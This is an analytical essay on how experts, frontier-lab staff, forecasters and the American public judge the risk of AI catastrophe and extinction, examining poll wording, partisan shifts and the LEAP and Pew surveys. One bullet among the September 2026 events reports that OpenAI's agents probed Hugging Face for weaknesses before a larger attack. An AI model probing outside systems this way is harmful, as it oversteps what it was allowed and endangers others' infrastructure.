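Staff at frontier labs need to be considered separately because they can see models that outsiders can't, and because they own stock in the companies and work with people who agree with them. Surveys that compare academia with industry don't isolate them, since "industry" also includes engineers at banks and carmakers. Karanam found about the same share of answers on existential risk in academia and industry.

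The closest thing to a count is the 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter on pacing AI development. The letter warned of "a real risk" that AI could improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it, but did not mention extinction, give a probability or call for an immediate slowdown.

That left room for a range of views among the signatories. Shengjia Zhao wrote that the labs were very close to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Laura Weidinger wrote that if AI proves as transformational as electricity, people should introduce it deliberately. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, signed partly to make it widely known that the labs might need to coordinate.

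The letter also doesn't show what share of eligible people signed it. Its 1,171 signatures would be 12 percent of the total if 10,000 people were eligible, and 4 percent if 30,000 were. Some of those who didn't sign will have disagreed, while others may have agreed but feared for their jobs or never seen the letter. The signatures show that many employees are concerned, which Hubinger's "we" could not, but they don't show what most employees think.

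The groups below differ in who answered, what they were asked to judge, or the period they were asked about.

| Population | Question | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers at leading venues, 2023 (1,321 answers) | Chance that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | None given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Chance that AI causes extinction | By 2100 | Median 3% |
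| Superforecasters, 2022 (88) | Chance that AI causes extinction | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI researchers in the London survey (3,718 answers) | What worries you most about AI? | None given | 3.4% existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control |
| Delphi panel, late 2025 (272) | Chance of over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous AI capabilities | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
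| Safety leaders at a summit, February 2026 (59) | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Field's sample of AI experts (111) | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | None given | 77% agreed |
| AI researchers, reported November 2026 | Views on the pace of frontier AI development | None given | More than half favoured slowing or stopping |
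| Frontier-lab employees, July 2026 | Letter asking for the means to pace AI development | None given | 1,171 signatures, share of staff unknown |

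## What opinion polls of the public find

Polls on AI catastrophe measure at least three things. Concern is how worried people say they are, perceived likelihood is how likely they think the catastrophe is, and salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with others, such as prices or health care. A person can score high on one and low on another. In an April 2023 YouGov poll that asked Americans about nine ways humanity might end, 62 percent thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42 percent were concerned about it. For AI the two figures were close, at 44 percent for likelihood and 46 percent for concern.

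### One question since 2023

Our World in Data points out that long-running, comparable data on opinion about AI is rare because most surveys measure it at a single point in time. The most useful series on extinction comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| When YouGov asked | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
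|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| March 2025 | | | | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The November 2023 figures come from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), the 2025 figures from YouGov (2025) and the latest from YouGov (2026).

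Concern fell and then recovered, and by the spring of 2026 it was almost exactly where it had started. The fall may be smaller than it looks. Each of the later polls has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the difference between any two of them has a margin of between 5 and 6 points. The 6-point rise between March and June 2025 only just exceeds that, and the 2-point rise after it could easily be chance. The share who were very concerned stayed between 16 and 19 percent in every poll where the table includes that figure.

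Americans' general view of AI changed more. The share who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025, and was 46 percent in spring 2026. So much of the recent hostility to AI probably has little to do with fear of extinction.

The two YouGov polls of April 2023 served partly as a test of whether earlier questions affected answers about extinction. The first poll asked about extinction straight after a question that mentioned the "profound risks to society and humanity" described in the open letter calling for a pause. Critics suspected that this had primed people to worry. In the second poll, YouGov moved the pause question to the end, asked about eight other threats as well, and let anyone who thought AI could not possibly end humanity skip the question about concern, which one in ten did. The total who were concerned was again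 46 percent, which suggests that the result does not depend much on the preceding questions.

Naming a cause may matter more. YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the human race ending, without mentioning any particular threat, and 43 percent said they were concerned. When it then asked about specific threats, 46 percent were concerned about AI ending the human race and 66 percent about nuclear weapons. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone who fears extinction by nuclear war also fears extinction. AI researchers made the same kind of error when AI Impacts asked them about loss of control.

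### Liberals become more worried

Liberals are now more likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending humanity, a division that the national figures don't show. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share who were concerned rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

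If a quarter of American adults are liberals, a 19-point rise among them would add nearly 5 points to the national total. But the total in the spring of 2026 was 45 percent, slightly below its 2023 level. So either much of the liberal rise came after that spring, or concern had fallen among moderates and people with no ideological label, or the spring poll was a few points too low by chance.

Other polls also show Democrats more worried than Republicans, though the gap varies. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago,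 in which about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. When YouGov asked in March 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned, a gap of only 9 points.

Democrats are now warier of AI than Republicans, but they used to be more trusting. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45 percent of Republicans, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). The obvious explanation for the reversal is that Donald Trump took office soon afterwards and sided with the industry against regulation. People often adopt the views of politicians they trust on unfamiliar issues, or take the opposite view from politicians they don't. Liberals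 may also have reacted to data centres or the behaviour of technology executives, and these polls can't separate such causes.

AI is not yet a settled partisan issue. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better able to handle AI, and about 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party on it.

### How wording produces 27 or 73 percent

Different questions about the same fear produce very different figures.

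| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 31 March–2 April 2026 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | The risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

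These four numbers come from four different questions, so arranging them by date does not show that fear rose sharply over the summer.

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), whose question was the easiest to agree with. Someone who thinks extinction very improbable can still be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" survival, whereas YouGov's wording is that AI "will cause" the end of the human race. A similar difference appeared in the spring of 2023, when YouGov's figure was 46 percent but Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61 percent of Americans told Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation. The Ipsos question also covered a broader outcome, since civilisation could collapse without everyone dying.

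The answer options also matter. YouGov surveys its panel online, and 18 percent of respondents chose "not sure" in 2026. Quinnipiac interviews people by telephone, and only about 2 percent gave no answer on human survival. Excluding those who were unsure, 54 percent of YouGov's respondents were concerned. By this rough measure, the "not sure" option accounts for about a third of the 28-point gap between the two polls. The rest could come from the wording, the different samples, the presence of an interviewer or the six months between the polls.

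International Business Times headlined its report on the Quinnipiac poll *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), but the 73 percent described as fearful includes the 35 percent of respondents who said they were only "somewhat concerned".

In a Politico poll of 2,064 people, conducted by the London company Public First, 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a "significant" risk and 26 percent saw a moderate one. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) follows the usual practice of adding all three groups, which gives 63 percent. Without the moderate group, the total is 37 percent.

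Putting a condition in a poll question also raises the figures. In a survey commissioned by the Future of Life Institute (2025), half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Someone who expects good safeguards could still agree. The institute campaigns for regulation, but a neutral sponsor might well have got a similar answer with the same wording.

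Some changes in wording make little or no difference to poll results. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three questions about a six-month pause in some AI development. A plain version got 57 percent support, one that cited the technology leaders' warning got 61 percent, and one that also included the critics' reply got 60 percent. Each group had only about 330 people, so these differences could be due to chance. In the first poll, only days earlier, the same question with the warning had drawn 69 percent support. Support may have fallen because excitement about the open letter was fading or because different questions came before this one. Answers to a repeated question can therefore reflect a short-lived reaction to the news, even when the wording is identical.

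Polls about extinction also don't show what people think would cause it. Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52 percent chose misuse by humans while 33 percent chose autonomous agents. Many of the 73 percent may therefore have had terrorists or hostile governments in mind rather than a machine that escapes control. Respondents had to pick one answer, so the 52 percent may also have worried about autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Harm is much broader than extinction, however, and those polled wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

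### Likely, but not a priority

The poll with the lowest figure for extinction also showed that this belief has little effect on people's political priorities. The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while 6 percent listed AI among their two most important issues. Of all the voters surveyed, 25 percent thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

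These figures imply that only about 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two issues. That is roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5 percent of everyone else (4 of the remaining 73 percentage points). Rounding makes both figures uncertain, but voters who thought AI would probably kill everyone seem to have been hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue.

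"Don't care" overstates it, though. Voters fail the test if they rank AI third, or if they think the danger is real but decades away or beyond any politician's power. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, mentioned the *Terminator* films when discussing where AI might lead, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

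Some people may also answer questions about extinction without having thought much about it. In April 2023, 25 percent of Americans told YouGov that an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 18 percent thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years from any cause. Probably far fewer were planning their lives around that. Some people in any sample will apparently call almost any catastrophe likely, so the 27 percent for AI should not all count as firm belief. But the figure for AI was 19 points higher than the figure for aliens in the 2023 poll, so people were not answering at random.

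YouGov's spring 2026 poll used the same scale to measure concern about AI ending the human race and 15 other dangers. While 18 percent of people were very concerned about AI ending the human race, 63 percent were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 54 percent about the loss of privacy and 45 percent about AI replacing jobs. The lowest share for any of the 15 other dangers was 37 percent, for AI reinforcing social biases.

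People sound much more engaged when a poll lets them rate several things as important. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Almost as many said the same about protecting workers, and most did about the environment and economic growth. These ratings show what people would approve of if someone else did it, while The Argument's ranking is closer to showing what might decide their vote.

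An issue that matters little to voters can quickly become important to them. Jain compares AI with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, polls showed that the public opposed such a decision, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, feared that only a crisis would make voters give AI the same attention.

### Did the September thread move opinion?

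The Politico poll began five days after Coxon's thread of 8 September 2026, and the AP-NORC poll began sixteen days after it, on 24 September. Neither poll's result can show on its own whether the thread changed opinion. The best way to find out would be to ask similar samples the same question shortly before and shortly after the thread.

Quinnipiac University offers the clearest comparison, asking whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The earlier results come from *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, which has almost the same title as the September poll.

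| Quinnipiac poll | More harm than good | More good than harm | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

The large change came before March 2026, many months before the thread. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll had a similar margin, the true change between them could range from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3, so a big rise in general pessimism is very unlikely.

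This result does not rule out a rise in fear of extinction. Coxon did not write about daily life, and someone he frightened might still expect AI to be useful for tasks such as email in the meantime. The six-month gap also means that opinion could have improved over the summer and then worsened again in September. Quinnipiac's question about human survival is much more relevant to the thread, but Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure for comparison.

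Other evidence suggests that concern did rise. YouGov concluded from its poll of 18 to 21 September that concerns were "rising quickly", and the 61 percent of liberals worried about AI ending humanity is far above the 2023 figure. Those two figures are three years apart, however, so the thread can't be credited with the whole increase.

Attitudes towards AI had also been worsening for some time. In the Rutgers survey, the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026, just before the thread. Fox News found in December 2025 that 63 percent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Gallup (2026) found in that year's survey with Bentley University that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years. Semafor reports that nearly 4 in 10 Americans, and nearly half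 of adults under 30, thought AI did more harm than good. The overall share had been 31 percent a year earlier.

Even a sharp jump between August and late September would be hard to credit to one thread, because so much else happened in those weeks:

- Other insiders spoke out. Alex Turner, who had left a research post at Google DeepMind in June, backed Coxon's account and described the job there as working out how to prevent such a disaster, Common Dreams reported.
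- On 12 September Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of development. Trump rejected the idea two days later, while Politico's pollster was still collecting answers.
- In mid-September it emerged that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack.
- Data centres became a prominent issue in the midterm election campaign.

The thread helped cause some of these events, or at least the attention they received, so its indirect effect may have been larger than its direct one. When several causes occur at about the same time, opinion polls can't measure how much each contributed to a change in opinion.

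In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26 percent thought such statements were marketing. But in the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked probability samples of about 1,300 adults the same core questions about AI in February–March and again in June–July 2026. A third round in late September would have been a better test, because it would have shown whether attitudes departed from their earlier trend. Interviewing the same people each time and asking whether they had seen the thread would have been better still.

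Almost all this evidence is American. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reports rising worry after September's warnings. But people can worry about AI's impact without fearing extinction, so the British result is weak evidence about whether the American pattern holds elsewhere. The liberal shift in particular may depend on American party politics.

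### Where people get their news

If alarming posts make people fear AI, people who get their news from social media might worry more than those who read newspapers or watch television. Pollsters break down responses by age, party and education more often than by news source. They sometimes also break them down by how much people know about AI or use it, which raises the same difficulties.

In April 2023, 63 percent of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 50 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 percent of those who knew hardly anything. Neither result shows that using or studying AI frightens people. Age may explain some of the difference between users and non-users, since young people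 use AI more and, in 2023, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 percent of those over 65.

YouGov found that frequent AI users and non-users were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70 and 69 percent. This is evidence against the idea that AI users are more anxious in general. Age could still be the explanation, because concern about nuclear weapons did not vary with age either.

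Age alone could make social media look frightening. Suppose a pollster interviews 100 people under 30 and 100 people over 65, and that social media has no effect at all on what they believe. If 80 of the younger group and 20 of the older group get their news mainly from social media, the 2023 rates of concern would produce this result:

| Main source of news | Under 30 | Over 65 | Number concerned | Share concerned |
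|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 80 | 20 | 48 + 6 = 54 | 54% |
| Other sources | 20 | 80 | 12 + 24 = 36 | 36% |

If social media users in a poll were 18 points more concerned about AI than other respondents only because of age, a journalist could wrongly blame TikTok for the difference. The pollster could remove this error by comparing people of the same age. But social media users may also differ in politics, income, trust in institutions or interest in technology, and nobody can adjust for differences the poll did not measure.

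Fear of AI can also affect what people see. Someone who already fears AI may follow accounts that discuss the danger, and ranking software will then show them more such posts. A poll taken at one moment would show that people with alarming feeds are alarmed, even if the feeds had changed nobody's mind. A poll could also miss a real effect. If alarming posts frightened young people, but young people also used AI more and found it helpful, the two effects could cancel out and the poll would show no link between news and fear.

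## Experts and the public asked the same questions

In spring 2026, 45 percent of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. The typical researcher in AI Impacts' survey had put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5 percent. The first figure is a share of people and the second is a probability, so they don't show that the public is nine times as alarmed as the experts. Suppose every American and every researcher thought the chance was exactly 5 percent and felt somewhat concerned about it. A poll on concern would give 100 percent for both groups, and a survey on probability would give 5 percent for both. Comparing the public's poll figure with the researchers' survey figure would then show a gap of 95 points, even though the two groups agreed completely.

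A matched comparison avoids this error by asking both groups about the same event over the same period. The definition of the event can greatly change the answer. In one 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI disaster by 2050 at 62 percent when a disaster meant 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and at 1 to 5 percent when it meant the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people. Answers can also depend on when people are asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compared a Harvard audience in March 2026 with AI researchers in 2023, so some of the difference may come from what happened in between.

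### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most detailed matched comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. The institute sends the panel five or six forecasting questions roughly once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, 119 were specialists in AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). More than half of these experts were economists or policy specialists, whereas AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published technical papers.

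The panel also has 60 superforecasters, most of whom finished in the top 2 percent of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Its public sample has about 1,400 Americans, mostly people who had worked hard on the institute's earlier online studies. The institute recruited extra Republicans over 50 and people with no more than a high-school education. It then weighted the answers to match the American population on age, gender, race, income, education and party.

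Experts receive about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. The institute also offers prizes for accuracy. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29.

According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the project, the public's median forecast implied less AI progress than the experts' in 71 percent of comparisons and more in 21 percent. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10 percent.

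### When the public was less alarmed

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62 percent chance and the median superforecaster 70 percent, while the public gave it 35 percent (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

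This result contradicts the common picture of calm experts and a frightened public, but it has little bearing on extinction. A plane crash caused by faulty AI software could meet the threshold, as could a cyberattack that killed nobody. Experts also disagree with one another about disasters of this size. The LEAP experts estimated that such an event, if it ever happened, had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, which implies an overall probability of about 16 percent by then. The Delphi panel in *Prioritizing risks from AI* was more pessimistic. It gave many separate risks more than a 10 percent chance over a similar period, even though its threshold for deaths was far higher. The public's 35 percent should therefore be compared only with the LEAP experts' answers.

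The institute also asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. Forecasters answered separately for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

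| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent. Each of these figures assumes that a particular scenario happens, so an overall estimate also depends on how likely each scenario is. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ruled out anything in between, would put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 6 percent.

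The institute's summary gives the public's answer for the smaller event but not for this one, so readers can't assume that the public was calmer about both. The answer format also affects the comparison. In the experiment by Karger and colleagues, changing the format cut the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction from 5 percent to about 1 in 15 million. A researcher could therefore make the public look more alarmed than experts, or far less, by giving the two groups different formats.

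### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's organisers corrected one of their early results because they had misdescribed the question. Their November 2025 report said that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. They had actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of what had happened. The 23 percent was therefore a predicted share of the panel, which is different from a probability in the same way that predicting a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55 percent chance of winning.

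*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post by the blogger titotal, credits Yarrow Bouchard with noticing the mistake and shows how far the vote share an expert expects can be from the probability she believes. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. She expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent if it doesn't. Her honest answer to the question would then be not 23 percent but the average vote share she should expect, which is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent.

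The organisers asked the question this way so that the forecasts could be scored. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. The organisers corrected the wording in the report and the announcement, and said that the error did not affect their main findings. But respondents had probably confused the two questions as well, as titotal points out, and correcting the report couldn't fix their answers. One superforecaster admitted to confusing them.

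The confusion also affects the comparison with the public, whose average answer was 26 percent. Some members of the public may have meant that rapid progress was fairly likely, and others that the panel would be easily impressed. The higher average therefore may not mean that the public expects faster progress than the experts, which would contradict most of the other results.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) separately argues that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress. The 2026 questions about catastrophe also used a slow scenario in which AI is a capable assistant, so the 2 percent in the table is not an estimate of the risk if progress stops. The question about 50 deaths or $100 billion asked directly for a probability, so the mistake does not affect the 62 and 35 percent figures.

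### Pew's two surveys

In 2024 the Pew Research Center put many of the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Pew had recruited the adults by randomly sampling home addresses, and it found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 conferences on AI, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technology. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Among the public, 51 percent felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15 percent of experts.

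LEAP's panel answered a similar question about the next 20 years in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5 percent of experts expected a positive effect, almost the same share as in Pew's survey. But 42 percent of LEAP's public sample also expected a positive effect, 25 points more than Pew found. American attitudes to AI mostly worsened between the two surveys, so the later date is unlikely to explain the difference. The surveys may have offered different answer options. LEAP's public sample may also be unusually favourable to AI, because it consists largely of people who choose to spend hours on online research tasks, and weighting by age or party would not correct for that.

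If LEAP's sample is unusually favourable to AI, Americans in general might put the chance of an AI disaster higher than 35 percent. Murphy and colleagues checked whether careless answers could explain the differences between experts and the public by comparing members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not. Neither group consistently expected more progress, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation but doesn't show that the sample shares the wider public's attitudes.

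### Seventy-one scenarios in Germany

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compares the two groups on extinction, which neither LEAP's summary nor Pew's main findings do. The researchers surveyed 1,100 Germans and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany, about 71 things AI might do within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of these on six-point scales, so about 230 members of the public but only about 25 experts rated each scenario. The researchers then converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100, which runs from "will not happen" to "will happen" for likelihood and from negative to positive for value.

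| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Value, experts | Value, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | −51 | −46 |
| is misused by criminals | +91 | +68 | −92 | −66 |
| destroys many jobs | +57 | +46 | +3 | −34 |
| creates many jobs | +16 | −31 | +44 | −5 |
| improves our health | +69 | +20 | +56 | +24 |

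These scores are not probabilities, so a score of −20 does not mean a 40 percent chance. On the original 1-to-6 scale, the public's average for the destruction of humanity was about 3.0 and the experts' was about 1.6. Both groups leaned towards thinking it would not happen, but the experts were much surer. The public was also much more inclined than the experts to expect a loss of control.

Part of this gap may come from how people use a rating scale. The public's likelihood scores varied much less across scenarios than the experts' did, which could happen if many people were unsure and chose an answer near the middle. Such answers would make the public look more worried than experts about events experts consider very unlikely, such as extinction, and less worried about events experts consider almost certain, such as criminal misuse. But this cannot fully explain the LEAP result, because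 people who were just unsure would have given the disaster about a 50 percent chance, and the public gave it 35 percent.

### Gaps by subject

Which group is more worried depends on the subject.

| Subject | What people judged | Experts | Public | More worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Positive effect on the US over 20 years (Pew, 2024) | 56% agreed | 17% agreed | Public |
| Benefits | Positive effect on the US over 20 years (LEAP, 2026) | 57.5% agreed | 42% agreed | Public |
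| Jobs | AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years (Pew) | 39% agreed | 64% agreed | Public |
| Present harms | Highly concerned about inaccurate information (Pew) | 70% | 66% | About equal |
| A major accident or attack | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 (LEAP) | 62% chance | 35% chance | Experts |
| Extinction | AI destroys humanity within ten years (Brauner and colleagues) | −76 | −20 | Public |
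| Regulation | Government will do too little, not too much (Pew) | 56% agreed | About 60% agreed | About equal |

The gap on jobs reverses for some occupations. In Pew's survey, 62 percent of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public. The German ratings help explain the overall gap. Experts there gave a slightly higher likelihood than the public that AI would destroy many jobs, but they also expected it to create many jobs, which the public did not.

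In Pew's survey, 62 percent of the public and 53 percent of experts lacked confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. Experts were more divided about companies. Six in ten university experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of experts who worked for companies.

The evidence in these studies is weakest on extinction. The comparison uses about 25 German and other European researchers, a ten-year period and a rating scale, and the fieldwork predates the incidents of 2026.

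### Knowledge

One explanation for the gap is that experts know more about AI. If so, the public should underestimate what AI can do, and there is some evidence that it does. In spring 2026 the institute asked LEAP's panel about a benchmark from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The benchmark measures the longest software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. The public's median forecast for the best result by the end of 2026 was 3 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts did only a little better, with a median forecast of 3.4 hours.

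Experts also changed their minds more than the public did as AI advanced. In summer 2025 and again nine months later, panel members rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

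Lower expectations of this kind could explain why the public rated a major disaster as less likely. Someone who doesn't expect AI to run power grids has little reason to fear that it will make them fail. That person would also expect fewer benefits from AI. Experts can therefore be both more hopeful about AI and more worried about accidents without contradicting themselves.

If knowledge explains the LEAP gap, people who learned more about AI would raise their estimate of a major accident, even if they lowered their estimate of extinction. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an analysis of the same 1,100 Germans, suggests that better AI literacy might lead people to see less risk. But Brauner and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as more risky.

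Superforecasters gave the highest estimate of a major disaster even though they were not chosen for their knowledge of AI, so specialist knowledge does not fully explain the differences between groups. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 contest between superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. On 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Careful forecasting may matter as much as expertise, and LEAP's superforecasters spent three times as long on each survey as the public did.

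### Values and who stands to gain

Two people can agree about what AI will do and still disagree about whether it is good. In the clearest example, from Germany, experts and the public both thought it likely that AI would destroy many jobs. But experts rated this outcome as roughly neutral (+3) and the public rated it as bad (−34), a gap that knowing more about AI would not by itself close.

Experts may worry less about AI because they expect to benefit from it. In Pew's survey, 76 percent of experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. Among the public, 43 percent expected AI to harm them. A researcher whose skills AI companies want has good reason to worry less about automation than a cashier does.

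Answers about relationships show a similar contrast. In LEAP's 2026 survey, 68 percent of experts and 67 percent of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. In Pew's survey, 37 percent of experts and 57 percent of the public were highly concerned about AI reducing connection between people. Experts may expect the same loss as the public but care less about it. But the two surveys used different samples and wording, so confirming this would require asking the same people both questions.

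Brauner and colleagues tried to measure values more directly by calculating how much people's overall opinion of AI depended on the benefits and risks they saw. Benefits counted 3.2 times as much as risks for experts and about twice as much for the public. They conclude that experts discount risks, but their appendix makes this less certain. When they repeated the calculation using average scores for each scenario instead of each person, risk had almost the same weight in both groups, and experts differed mainly in giving benefits a little more weight.

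Differences in values also can't directly explain the gap between 62 and 35 percent, because respondents were estimating how likely a disaster is, not judging how bad it would be.

### Who becomes an expert, and who answers

Experts who choose to answer a survey may differ from those who don't. The LEAP organisers listed 4,013 people in the four fields, and 280 of them, about 7 percent, completed at least one survey. Others joined in other ways, such as by recommendation. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28 percent of respondents, compared with 14 percent of those invited. Staff of leading AI labs were underrepresented, at 8 percent of respondents and 18 percent of those invited.

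Murphy and colleagues adjusted for both differences and found that their overall results hardly changed. That check covered only the first three surveys, which did not yet include the question about a major disaster. But the superforecasters' answers are good evidence that the gap did not arise because worried experts were more likely to take part. The institute invited 67 superforecasters and 60 took part, so at most seven stayed away for lack of interest. The median estimate among those 60 was 70 percent, twice the public's.

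Self-selection is also too weak to explain the gap on benefits in Pew's survey. Among Pew's experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure was 56 percent, which implies that about three quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50 percent, still almost three times the public's 17 percent.

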